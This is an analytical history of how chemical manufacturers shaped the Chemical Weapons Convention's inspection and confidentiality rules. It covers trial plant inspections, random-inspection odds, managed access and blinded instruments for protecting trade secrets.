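Australia and the United States announced in March 1989 that they would hold a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra. They originally wanted it to deal with trade in the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Many developing countries objected because they regarded export controls as discriminatory and feared losing access to technology. The same dispute had divided governments at the Paris meeting in January.

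The Australians then changed the subject of the conference. In June their foreign minister told the Geneva negotiators that it would support the treaty talks. The Group of 21, which spoke for nonaligned countries in Geneva, remained wary and warned in August that the conference must not become an alternative to the negotiations or a way to promote export controls.

The conference opened on 18 September 1989 and lasted five days. Bernauer counts 66 states, and the Office of Technology Assessment puts attendance at about 400 delegates. Libya and Syria stayed away. In a joint statement halfway through the week, the industry representatives expressed their abhorrence of chemical warfare and promised to work with governments for a global ban. Tom Reynolds, the chief delegate of Australia's industry, told reporters that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement "on anything."

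Accounts differ on who supported the statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* attributes it to representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers. The Office of Technology Assessment says the industry representatives at Canberra accounted for about 95 percent of the world's production capacity. The Office's figure is more plausible, because a few large companies own most of the capacity and thousands of small producers own the rest. The newspaper also lists Iran and Iraq among the parties to the agreement, whereas the Office names only trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe.

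According to the Los Angeles Times, the major producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and the confidentiality of industrial secrets was a key issue in Geneva. American, European, Japanese and Australian manufacturers had negotiated behind the scenes for months before the conference. The last obstacle was the developing countries' fear that a ban would hold back their economies.

The statement addressed that fear by calling for a treaty that protected the free exchange of chemicals and the transfer of technology for economic development. This required no concession from the Western companies, which also wanted to sell with fewer restrictions. The conference's sponsors had planned it as a way to control the chemical trade, but it ended with the industry and the developing countries both calling for freer trade.

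The producers supported inspections only in general terms. They wanted an "effectively verifiable" treaty but left negotiators to decide which plants inspectors would visit and what they would see there. In June 1992, governments were still arguing over how much of the industry to cover.

Bernauer nevertheless thought the statement very valuable. He argued that active support from manufacturers would remove possible opposition in advance, making it easier to conclude a sound treaty and get it through national parliaments. Two decades later, Trapp called the support of industry and civil society critical to ratification in many countries. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, credits the agreement itself more to political change in the Soviet Union, which eased the mistrust that had held up the talks for years. Industry support probably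 mattered more for ratification than for the decision to have a treaty.

### The industry forum in Geneva

At Canberra the associations also announced a permanent forum to advise the negotiators. Industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan had met in Switzerland every year since 1987. At their last meeting before Canberra, from 26 to 30 June 1989, representatives of five associations held talks with one another and with government delegations. The forum was meant to make these contacts regular and to include companies from outside the industrialized world.

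It did not achieve that wider membership. The Office of Technology Assessment lists six participants: CMA, CEFIC, and the national associations of Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. In a letter printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), CMA later told senators that its work with foreign associations had succeeded in "forging an international industry position." That position came from companies in rich countries, which already had large chemical industries and valuable secrets to protect.

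According to the same letter, CMA exerted its influence through people from its member companies, who traveled frequently to Geneva over five years and advised other governments' delegations as well as the American one. CMA could therefore explain a practical problem, such as how a plant records its output, directly to the diplomats who were raising objections, without relying on the American government to win every argument.

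The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with several of the treaty's limits on intrusive inspections and some of its safeguards for trade secrets. But the forum also asked that inspectors be allowed to visit far more plants.

### The proposal of June 1991

The inspection system negotiators were then considering concentrated on plants that handled dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. A government could have cheated by making a nerve agent ingredient in an ordinary factory that had never produced a listed chemical. Inspectors would have visited that factory only if another government had demanded a challenge inspection.

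In June 1991 CMA and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to close this gap. They proposed that every chemical plant in the world capable of making warfare agents or their precursors be subject to random inspection, provided the inspection procedures let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

The associations proposed routine visits to plants chosen at random, with no accusation and with safeguards for trade secrets. Some accounts credit the industry with endorsing inspections "anytime, anywhere," but the proposal did not go that far, and the phrase belongs to the debate over challenge inspections. The associations made the proposal before 1992, although Will Carpenter, who led CMA's work on the treaty, published an article about it in March of that year.

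According to the Office of Technology Assessment, broader coverage suited Western companies because it would spread inspections more fairly among countries and discourage governments from using ordinary plants to make weapons. Each additional plant would also face only a small chance of a visit. A Western company that already expected inspections thus had little to lose if inspectors could also visit its competitors in Asia, Latin America or Eastern Europe.

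The safeguards and random selection also help explain why CMA had changed its position since 1987. Extending regular, detailed inspections to thousands more plants would have been very expensive and would have exposed many trade secrets. Occasional visits under protective rules were much easier to accept. Rabta had also made the old approach look inadequate by showing how a country could set out to build its own weapons plant with foreign help. The industry may have responded to both considerations, but random selection is the clearer explanation because it directly reduced the burden of the expansion on each company.

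The proposal also extended inspections to many small American and European firms, including specialty manufacturers like Dixie Chemical, which had more secrets to lose than the large producers. But not all small companies objected. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose more than 260 members were typically small businesses, also supported ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

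### Why governments narrowed the proposal

The US government at first favored the industry's plan, but then realized that the plan would affect some secret American military sites that produced or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. If every capable plant was open to routine inspection, foreign inspectors could visit these sites without anyone first accusing the United States of a violation. American negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of the plants that inspectors could visit.

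American chemical companies had thus asked for broader routine inspections than their own government would accept. This fits the Office of Technology Assessment's observation that American diplomats in the negotiations often spoke of protecting companies' trade secrets, but that protecting military and intelligence secrets was a much greater problem, especially in challenge inspections.

Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage because they feared that inspections would burden their young chemical industries. They had less to gain than Western countries from a fairer distribution of inspections, since a system confined to dual-use chemicals would have sent most inspectors to Western plants. The industry's proposal would have sent more inspectors to plants in developing countries.

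By 1992 the hardest question in the negotiations on civilian plants had become how much of the industry to cover. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992), by the chairman of the negotiating committee, records the slogans of the debate. Some delegations wanted a "deep and narrow" system, with thorough inspections of a few plants, while others wanted a "broad and shallow" one, with light inspections of many. A third group wanted to inspect only the plants that made listed chemicals.

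Under the chairman's compromise, every site above the output thresholds for unlisted organic chemicals would go on a list. Inspections of these sites would not begin until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, and members could decide otherwise during the third. Inspections would focus on plants whose products contained phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and inspectors would have only limited access. The chairman reasoned that nobody could settle every practical question in advance for a system that no country had yet tried.

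He also made concessions on Schedule 3. Only producers would have to accept inspections, and the production threshold for inspection was near the high end of the figures under discussion. The draft gave governments no right to nominate particular Schedule 3 plants for inspection and left that question open for plants that made unlisted chemicals. Nominations mattered to companies because a government could have used them to send inspectors to its own industry's competitors.

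The chairman linked broad inspection coverage to trade. Developing countries wanted treaty members to stop restricting chemical exports to one another, while other governments insisted on their right to control their exports. His draft assumed that inspections would build confidence and that trade could become freer as confidence grew. He argued that this process might stall if the treaty left most of the industry unchecked, which gave countries that disliked inspections a reason to accept some.

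The final system covered far more plants than the early drafts but fewer than the industry had suggested, partly because the treaty defined a relevant plant differently. The industry wanted to count plants by whether they could make a weapon, but for unlisted chemicals the treaty counts them by how much they produce. A small, versatile plant that makes 20 tonnes of a fluorine compound a year falls below the treaty's 30-tonne threshold, even if its equipment could make a warfare agent. Output is much simpler to measure than capability, but measuring it leaves out some of the plants that a cheating government might find most useful.

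### How often inspectors can come

The broad inspection system is light. The treaty caps annual visits to a country's Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities at three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. Dividing the cap by the number of sites gives the average chance that any one site will be visited in a given year.

A country can receive three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5 percent of its sites, up to a limit of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive eight, which gives its average site an 8 percent chance of inspection each year. The Office of Technology Assessment's rough estimate in 1993 was that the United States had about 11,000 such sites. The formula would give 553 inspections, but the limit of 20 reduces the average American site's chance to 0.18 percent a year, or one inspection every 550 years.

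The table below extends the calculation to other countries and to a ten-year period. It assumes that the OPCW makes every visit the treaty allows and is equally likely to choose any site. In practice, the OPCW can make fewer visits, and it is more likely to choose some plants than others.

| Sites declared | Maximum visits per year | Average chance per site, one year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
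|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 89% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 10% |
| 11,000 | 20 | 0.18% | 2% |

The 1993 estimate of 11,000 sites was far too high for the treaty as the United States expected to apply it. In 1997 the Clinton administration counted about 2,000. At that number, the average site subject to the limit still had only about a 1 percent chance of a visit each year, though this was more than five times the chance implied by the 1993 estimate.

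The limit favors countries with large chemical industries. The United States can receive no more of these visits than a country with 340 sites. A country with 20 sites receives far fewer visits, but each of its plants is 20 times as likely to be inspected as a plant in a country with 2,000. This also makes the system a better deterrent in countries with few plants. Inspectors would probably visit a plant used for secret weapons production within ten years if it were one of 20 declared plants, but probably not if it were one of 2,000.

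Western companies thus secured broader coverage at very little risk to most of their own plants. Their Schedule 2 sites still faced heavier inspections, which the limit does not cover. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected inspectors to visit about 40 American commercial sites each year. No more than 20 of these could be Schedule 3 plants or makers of unlisted chemicals, so at least 20 had to be Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites. The administration had counted fewer than 46 Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites nationwide, so each had, on average, a better than two in five chance of being inspected in a given year.

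## Trial inspections at chemical plants

Among ordinary commercial plants, those that handled Schedule 2 chemicals faced the heaviest inspections under the treaty, and the United States held its first two trial inspections at such plants. In a trial inspection, a government sent its own experts to a domestic plant to practice the procedures in the draft treaty, and could then report the results to the negotiators in Geneva. While the rules could still change, the company learned what inspectors would ask for, how much of it was secret and what a visit would cost.

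The Netherlands held an early trial inspection in the winter of 1985–86, and the negotiators asked for more in 1988. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis 1989), in the New York Times, reported that the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had held trials by March 1989. Up to 15 more countries planned to follow within weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment put the worldwide total in 1993 at more than 200, including some at government sites.

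The United States accounted for seven of these, five of them mock inspections and two simulations. A photo caption in the same report says four American trials took place at commercial chemical plants. The figures are compatible if the fifth mock inspection was at a government site.

### The Akzo plant in West Virginia

Akzo Chemicals, a subsidiary of a Dutch company, volunteered its plant at Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, for the first American trial. According to Lewis, the government carried out the trial under an agreement with CMA, which also sent an observer. The plant made dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a flame retardant on Schedule 2 that can also be converted into nerve agents. Officials first visited in December 1988 and then negotiated a facility agreement. A team of six returned for two and a half days in February 1989.

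The inspectors wanted to know whether the plant had made any warfare agents, made more DMMP than it declared, or diverted any DMMP. Two of them spent about three hours comparing a year's deliveries of the main raw material with the plant's stocks and shipments. They spent another eight hours on the daily logs of the main reactor to work out how much DMMP it had made and when it had stood idle. Their colleagues later checked the logs of two other reactors. The totals matched Akzo's declaration to within 1 percent, the margin of error in weighing the chemicals.

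This was the slowest part of the inspection, even though Akzo's plant was easy to audit. The plant made only three products from the main raw material and had no significant waste to account for. The inspectors still needed 16 kinds of document, from suppliers' data to waste manifests.

In the American report, printed in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament (1989), officials concluded that a company would have to disclose a substantial amount of proprietary information during an inspection. They also concluded that this would not be enough to catch a determined cheat, who could leave a batch out of the books or keep a second, false set. They therefore suggested instruments to monitor the equipment between visits, some random sampling, and analysis of samples at the inspectors' own laboratory. All of these would have given outsiders more information about the plant, so officials also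 wanted strict limits on who could see confidential data, and penalties and financial liability for leaks.

The trial was a weak test of whether inspectors would steal secrets. Two of the six inspectors worked for Akzo, and the other four worked for the US government. The two sides had agreed on the date three weeks in advance, and the plant had adjusted its schedule to be making DMMP when the team arrived. Akzo learned how much inspectors would need to see, but it did not learn how a competitor's engineer could use that information.

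### What European plants held back

West Germany held a trial on 9 February 1989 at a plant with more to keep confidential. The plant made about 100 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical used in medicines and resins, and used the same equipment to make about 30 other products. Five inspectors completed the inspection in one day, two weeks after a preparatory visit.

The company and the inspectors agreed beforehand on how to treat the company's confidential data. Inspectors could read the production quantities, but the documents containing them stayed locked up at the plant. The company covered the temperature, pressure, additives and duration of the reaction in the plant's logbook so that inspectors could not see them. It also covered the names of suppliers and customers in its business papers but left the countries of destination visible.

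The inspectors could still confirm the declared quantities. To check whether any of the chemical was missing, they had to know how much raw material had gone in and how much product had come out, and they could take the expected yield from the scientific literature. They did not need to know the exact reactor conditions, the information a competitor would most want.

West German officials trusted company records more than the Americans did. They argued in their report to the Conference on Disarmament that a large chemical business's documents depend on one another in so many ways that significant falsification was virtually impossible. They did not think this was true of smaller firms or isolated plants. Akzo had staged no violation, and the West Germans mentioned none, so neither trial could show which government was right.

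A French trial in March 1989 included a staged violation. The plant secretly diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical, and the three inspectors detected it, although the company had concealed its prices and the names of its suppliers and customers. The inspectors had to take notes in books with numbered pages, which the plant collected every evening. They needed monthly production figures going back several years to check for discrepancies. Their success suggests that a company can hide a good deal of commercial information without making an inspection useless. But the trial tested only one small diversion, and a plant cheating on its government's orders might have hidden it better.

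These trials left open how much of a plant inspectors had to see. Dutch officials held another trial in the first half of 1989, at a complex with more than 100 reactors. They found that inspectors needed to see only one reactor, with its storage and waste lines, to check that the plant had used a listed chemical as declared. But most of the other reactors could have run the same process. To make sure none of them was producing warfare agents, inspectors would have to examine the whole complex, or at least a large part of it. A company could protect its other products by limiting inspectors to one reactor, but they would then learn much less about whether the site was making weapons.

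### The Alcolac plant in Baltimore

The second American trial, in March 1990, took place at an Alcolac plant in Baltimore that made thiodiglycol, the immediate precursor of mustard agent. Officials practiced the full sequence for a Schedule 2 site: the company's declaration, a first visit, a facility agreement, and a routine inspection.

Alcolac installed a locked container at the plant for the sensitive documents and drawings that inspectors would want again on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report but, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or descriptions of operating procedures. The Akzo, West German and French plants had also kept sensitive papers on site. Keeping the papers there made them harder to steal or copy later, but inspectors could still remember what they had read.

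### The spying test at Monsanto

The third American trial, in September 1990, tested how much an inspector could learn and remember from a visit. It took place at Monsanto's plant in Luling, Louisiana, which made a phosphorus-based herbicide. Officials practiced a challenge inspection with managed access, which lets a site cover or withhold sensitive things.

The trial also tested whether soil, water and air samples taken outside a building could reveal what process a plant was running, and how far away inspectors could collect them. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe this part of the trial in *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*. One of the test substances was an intermediate in the production of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Such samples could let inspectors check a building without entering it, but a competitor could also use them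 to learn what the company was making.

For the spying test, Monsanto put one of its chemical engineers, who did not know how the Luling plant operated, on the inspection team and told him to collect as much useful proprietary information as he could. By looking at the equipment and reading the plant's records, he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

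The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had advantages that a real inspector would lack. He could spend two and a half days on nothing but spying, while a real inspector would also have to carry out the inspection. The plant's staff also watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team.

In other ways, a real spy might do better. An industrial security expert told the Office of Technology Assessment that an inspector could learn a lot from a visit if he knew exactly what to look for, and that a spy would arrive with detailed knowledge of the plant and a list of questions. A competitor's engineer who had spent years on the same product might notice an unusual valve or temperature that meant nothing to the engineer in Monsanto's test. The test showed that a trained engineer could steal something valuable, but not how likely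 this was during an ordinary inspection.

CMA very probably knew the result when it proposed broader inspections in June 1991, because the head of its treaty work came from Monsanto, so it had good reason to make its proposal conditional on safeguards for companies. The trials came too late to explain its original support for the treaty.

### How a visit can leak secrets

The engineer at Luling relied on what he could see and on the plant's records. The table below lists the five routes that industry analysts had identified, each with a precaution that companies used in the trials or that the Office of Technology Assessment suggested.

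| Source of the leak | What a competitor could learn | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Container labels and shipping manifests | Suppliers, and the type and purity of raw materials | Cover the label or turn the container around |
| Instrument panels | Exact temperature and pressure of a reaction | Cover the panel |
| Residues in valves and seals | Other products made on the same line | Test only for the chemicals relevant to the inspection |
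| Piping and instrument diagrams | Flow rates and other process conditions, when combined with a view of the plant | Keep the diagrams in a locked container on site |
| Plant records | Customers, yields and operating methods | Cover names and reaction conditions |

Taping over a label causes little trouble, but covering a control panel can get in the way of the people running the plant. Records are harder to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment thought they arguably posed the greatest risk to trade secrets, but the inspectors relied on them to confirm the quantities at Akzo and the West German plant. A company could keep separate accounts for its listed chemicals, but inspectors might then insist on seeing the rest to check that the separate accounts were accurate.

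Companies also had to worry about facts that were harmless on their own but revealing in combination. A study that CMA commissioned in 1992 looked at the reports American companies already had to file with regulators. It found that a trained engineer could reconstruct a company's technology by combining items that did not individually deserve protection with other available information. An inspector could do the same with a diagram, a glance at a reactor and a delivery record.

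A leak could also happen without a planted spy. An honest inspector might reveal a secret while discussing work with colleagues, and a less honest one might come across a valuable process by chance and offer it to a former employer. Planting a spy would be difficult because a company or government would have to get the right person onto the team that visited the right plant. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that hiring, bribing or blackmailing one of the target's employees would almost certainly be easier and cheaper.

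A 1992 survey supports this view to some extent. Eight of the eleven American chemical companies that answered it reported a total of 21 attempts to take their confidential information. Current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents, and foreign companies or governments in 35 percent. But only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed across all industries replied, and those that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to reply.

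### What an inspection costs

Akzo put the cost of its trial at $10,000, for about 100 hours of staff time and the use of its laboratory. The whole exercise, including more than a year of planning, cost about $100,000. It had little effect on production, but American officials warned that the inspection could have slowed or stopped some operations without the company's full cooperation.

The Defense Department's estimates were far higher. It thought preparing for an inspection could cost $200,000 to $500,000 at the most sensitive sites. These were large, complex plants with extensive areas relevant to the treaty and highly secret work, such as making composite materials for stealth aircraft. They would have to train escorts, cover equipment and hold their own practice inspections.

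The estimates differ mainly because labor is most of the cost, and plants with more to hide need more people to hide it. Akzo made no special physical preparations and already knew two of its inspectors. Industry representatives warned that Akzo's figure was unreliable because real inspections would probably follow different procedures and involve foreigners. The French trial required long preparations and took supervisors the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's working time. At 40 hours a week, that is about 520 hours, or five times what Akzo reported.

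The Defense Department's figures may have been too high even for sensitive plants. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that some expenses, such as covers for equipment, would occur only once. It thought the Department had probably overestimated the staff needed, and it expected costs to fall as companies gained experience. But a company could face a large bill if it chose to shut down a production line during a visit or move it to protect another product.

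The first inspections under the treaty cost less than the Defense Department had feared. GAO's *Arms Control* reported that the first seven American companies inspected put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000. The most expensive visit cost about half the low end of the Department's range, and the cheapest cost less than Akzo's trial. GAO cautioned against drawing conclusions from so few companies.

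The government had not set up a fund to cover these costs, so companies expected to pay them. Defense contractors hoped for reimbursement, and firms without government contracts objected that this would give the contractors an unfair advantage.

For a company with valuable secrets, the risk of a leak could easily matter more than the cost of hosting inspectors. The chemical companies in the 1992 survey put their losses from six of the reported incidents at $86.25 million, or about $14.4 million per incident. At that average, a one in 1,400 chance of losing a secret during an inspection would mean an expected loss of about $10,000, as much as Akzo spent on its entire trial. The survey did not explain how the companies calculated their losses, and they may have exaggerated them. But even if the true average was a tenth as large, a one in 140 chance of a leak would produce the same expected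 loss.

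## The confidentiality protections industry obtained

American negotiators argued the chemical industry's case in Geneva. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995), a collection of scripts for government seminars aimed at chemical companies, says the negotiators consulted the industry repeatedly. It says they defended the industry's positions on confidential business information, facility agreements and limits on how intrusive inspections could be, all of which are in the final treaty. The government held the seminars to win companies over, so its account may be flattering, but the Office of Technology Assessment broadly confirms it. The Office traces the treaty's Confidentiality Annex to suggestions from the world's chemical companies, and found that negotiators added some inspection rules, including limits on testing samples, at the industry's request.

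Companies probably got some of their protection because defense ministries had secrets of their own to keep. The Confidentiality Annex covers military sites as well as commercial ones, and managed access is part of the rules for challenge inspections, which can take place at any military base.

### The Confidentiality Annex

The treaty's annexes are as binding on its members as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. One of them, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, covers the information the organization gets from declarations and inspections. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs for its work. Inspectors may not record things they happen to notice that are unrelated to the treaty.

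OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their jobs, and their written job descriptions specify how much they may see. The OPCW notifies a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that government's territory. The OPCW must also, as far as possible, keep its records in a form that does not identify the plant they describe. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this kind of precaution might be the most effective, because it makes the information less useful to a spy. It would work less well for a chemical that only two or three plants make.

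Governments decide what is confidential. The OPCW's Director-General can also protect information whose release might harm a government or the treaty. A company that wants its data protected has to ask its own government to designate it as confidential.

An early draft of the treaty, which appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989), was more detailed and had four levels of secrecy. The lowest covered information for the public, and the next two covered information for member governments and for OPCW staff. The highest covered blueprints and process data, which inspectors could read at the plant but never take away. The final treaty left members to approve a classification system later, which they did in a policy that the OPCW (1997) adopted the month after the treaty took effect. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement*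 (2008), the organization judges an item's sensitivity partly by how much its disclosure could harm a government or company, and partly by the advantage it could give someone else.

The final text also weakened a rule that would have helped companies. The draft required highly sensitive papers that inspectors needed only for one plant to be kept locked up there. The treaty provides only that they "may" be kept there, so a company that wants this protection should have it written into its facility agreement.

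Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends. The Annex separately forbids former staff to disclose what they learned, with no time limit. But the personal agreement can easily lapse while a secret is still valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment reported, for example, that developing and testing a new pesticide took ten years on average.

Governments as well as inspectors handle a company's data, because the OPCW passes parts of each country's declarations to other member governments. Some of these governments own chemical companies or work closely with them. Recipients must protect the information at the level the OPCW has set and explain on request how they handle it, but the Annex provides no way to check their answers.

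### Facility agreements

A facility agreement specifies how the general rules apply to one plant, including where confidential papers will be kept. The government and the OPCW conclude it, and the company is not a party. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration expected to manage inspections of companies. Before the ratification vote, it told senators that under the draft American law, companies would help prepare for the negotiations and have the right to attend them.

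Under the OPCW's *Verification Annex*, the two sides draft the agreement during the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site and have 90 days afterward to conclude it. The company therefore has no agreement in place during its first inspection, when everything in the plant is new to the inspectors. The Bureau of Export Administration planned to reduce this risk by working out drafts with companies in advance.

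An agreement can also limit what a company can protect later. If another government demands a challenge inspection of the same site, inspectors get unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets, and the host can restrict them only beyond those boundaries. A company that granted too much access in a routine agreement could not easily withdraw it.

### Managed access

The idea behind managed access appears in the challenge inspection provisions of the Conference on Disarmament's 1989 draft. Inspectors would have had whatever access they thought necessary. The accused government could suggest ways to protect sensitive equipment, which the inspectors would have followed as far as they saw fit. In exceptional cases, the government could propose an alternative to full access. The negotiators had not agreed whether to inspect anyway or refer the matter to the Executive Council if the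 accuser rejected the alternative.

The final treaty gives the host much more control. The OPCW's Verification Annex requires the two sides to negotiate how much access inspectors get to each place, and it lets the host protect sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may take any measures it needs to protect national security and may take account of its constitution's rules on property and searches, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it withholds does not violate the treaty.

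The treaty allows the host to remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the testing of samples to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, the host can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms and look only at those. If inspectors choose 5 of 50 similar rooms and only one contains evidence of a violation, they have a 10 percent chance of picking it. If ten rooms contain evidence, they have a 69 percent chance of picking at least one. Choosing rooms this way therefore protects most of a site's secrets and is better at detecting large violations than small ones.

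Managed access also applies to some routine inspections. At a Schedule 2 site without a facility agreement, it governs access to areas outside the declared plant. Plants that make unlisted chemicals have the lightest obligations and can use managed access throughout the visit, so they can hide the most from inspectors.

### Samples, equipment and time limits

Taking a sample off site exposes a company's chemistry to strangers. The Office of Technology Assessment said that a plant could ask inspectors to do all their tests on site and look only for chemicals covered by the treaty. The treaty's wording is weaker, because it has inspectors test samples on site only "where possible" and lets them send samples from a Schedule 2 plant to outside laboratories if they think it necessary. At least two approved laboratories must then analyze the samples, and they return any unused material to the OPCW,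 not the company. The company can keep part of every sample, which lets it check the results but does not protect its secrets.

Some analysts worried that an inspector might bring an instrument with a hidden memory chip that stored the full results. The treaty lets the host examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and turn away anything that lacks the OPCW's approval. The Office of Technology Assessment also wanted instruments designed so that no stored data could leave the site without plant officials' consent.

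Advance notice gives companies time to cover what they want to keep secret, and a short visit gives a spy less time to look. Inspectors can stay past the time limit only if the host agrees, and they may make no more than two routine visits a year to the same Schedule 2 site, Schedule 3 site or maker of unlisted chemicals. For Schedule 1 sites, the American Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2015) sets no fixed length and leaves it to the facility agreement.

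The time limit protects Schedule 2 plants less than it seems to. In the trial at Luling, Monsanto's engineer learned something valuable in two and a half days, and a Schedule 2 inspection can last four days. Only the 24-hour limit for other commercial plants would have stopped the engineer sooner.

### Refusing an inspector

Many of the people best qualified to inspect a chemical plant have worked in one and might want to go back. Some analysts thought inspectors should not be allowed to work for private companies for at least five years. Others wanted the OPCW to hire nobody from industry and train its own inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested long-term careers at the OPCW, which would give inspectors less reason to sell secrets, but doubted the organization could afford many.

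The negotiators let each government reject individual inspectors instead. The OPCW sends its members the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors. A government then has 30 days to refuse any of them in writing, without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect and cannot remove anyone from a team the OPCW has already announced. Otherwise a government could use objections to delay an inspection. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council.

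This right, too, belongs to governments. The Bureau of Export Administration promised to screen the list and reject anyone it found unsuitable, but a company that distrusted a particular inspector would have to persuade the Bureau. Screening can exclude someone with known ties to a competitor or an intelligence service, but not an honest recruit who comes across a valuable process years later and decides to sell it.

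### Inspecting an invented thiodiglycol plant

Suppose a company called Hartwell makes 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year from 300 tonnes of its main raw material. Published methods would yield only 375 tonnes. Hartwell gets the other 25 tonnes by using a secret catalyst, a substance that promotes the reaction without being used up.

Hartwell is far above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. Every year it declares the plant's capacity, exact output and location, down to the building, as well as the purposes of the thiodiglycol and the countries that buy it. It does not have to declare catalysts, temperatures or pressures. Companies would have preferred to report output in broad ranges, but the treaty allows that only for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. On request, other governments can obtain the plant's name, owner, address and main activities, and the name of the chemical, but not the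 plant's capacity or output.

The OPCW gives Hartwell's government 48 hours' notice and the inspectors' names. Hartwell's staff move the drums of catalyst out of sight, tape over the temperature and pressure gauges, and lock up the papers on the reaction. When the team arrives, managers brief it for up to three hours. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the briefing covers access restrictions and confidentiality rules, so Hartwell can use it to point out what it considers secret.

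The inspectors follow the pipes from the raw material tanks to the reactor and on to storage. The treaty's list of areas they may inspect includes the outside of the reactor but not the inside, where the catalyst is. If they want a photograph, plant staff take it, and each side keeps a copy. Staff also draw a sample from the production line while the inspectors watch. Traces of the catalyst could reveal the secret, so Hartwell suggests sampling after the filter that holds it back. It also asks the inspectors to use an instrument that displays only listed chemicals.

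Hartwell cannot protect its records so easily. The inspectors compare the raw material with the product and find 25 tonnes more product than the published methods would give. No material is missing, but the inspectors now know that Hartwell has an unusually good process.

The secret would also make it easier to cheat. If Hartwell recorded only 375 tonnes and sent the other 25 to a weapons program, its books would match the published yield. The inspectors can rule this out only if they know the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment counted that figure among the data that companies should not have to reveal. Hartwell could let the inspectors measure the yield of one batch and keep their notes in a locked cabinet at the plant. They would learn how well the catalyst works but not what it is. This check could still fail if Hartwell ran that batch without the catalyst.

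Suppose an inspector notices a locked room where Hartwell prepares the catalyst, and asks what is inside. The government's escort can object that the question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors put the question in writing. They can also ask to enter the room. Whether they may enter depends on the facility agreement or, if there is none, on the rules of managed access. Hartwell might let them look in from the doorway, or let them wipe the floor and test the sample only for listed chemicals.

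If the inspectors are still not satisfied, they cannot force their way in. They immediately tell the OPCW about the unanswered question and record it in their report. The Director-General then asks the government for an explanation and, if doubts remain, informs the Executive Council. Hartwell can keep its secret for the moment, but doing so draws its own government into an international dispute. An American company might not be able to keep its secret at all, because the Bureau of Export Administration said the government would get a search warrant if a company refused access.

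Before leaving, the inspectors give Hartwell's government their preliminary findings and a list of everything they are taking away. Their final report, due within ten days, may contain only facts relevant to the treaty.

### Blinded instruments

The kind of instrument Hartwell asked for is called "blinded." It is usually a gas chromatograph linked to a mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its components and produces a pattern, or spectrum, for each. A computer compares these spectra with a library of known chemicals. Normally the operator can see every spectrum, including those of a company's secret ingredients. The blinded version makes the comparison without showing the spectra and displays only the listed chemicals it finds.

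Some lawyers argued that an instrument that revealed only banned chemicals would also respect the US Constitution's limits on searches. They compared it to a trained dog, which the Supreme Court has allowed police to use to sniff a package without a warrant because the dog reveals only whether the package contains illegal drugs.

The main technical objection is that a blinded instrument can find only the chemicals in its library, so it would miss a new chemical agent. An ordinary instrument would not identify the new agent either, but it would let a chemist see the full spectrum, which a blinded instrument hides. The chemist might then notice something suspicious and investigate.

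Supporters can reply that programmers can set the instrument to detect whole families of agents, including new variants of known nerve agents. This fits the treaty, which lists families as well as individual chemicals. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the instrument would miss an agent with an entirely new structure, such as a rare biological toxin.

Inspectors could also begin with a crude test for the building blocks of chemical agents, such as fluorine or certain phosphorus bonds, and use a more revealing instrument only if they found any. This would protect most companies' secrets and might catch some new agents. However, the test would miss a few known agents that contain none of the usual elements, and traces of ordinary pesticides could cause false alarms.

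Blinding also makes it harder to interpret a positive result. A blinded instrument gives only the probability of a match, but a chemist usually has to examine the spectrum to decide whether a close match is real. The instrument could therefore report a match that nobody could confirm or rule out without the hidden data. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that blinded instruments were the best way to reconcile inspections with trade secrets.

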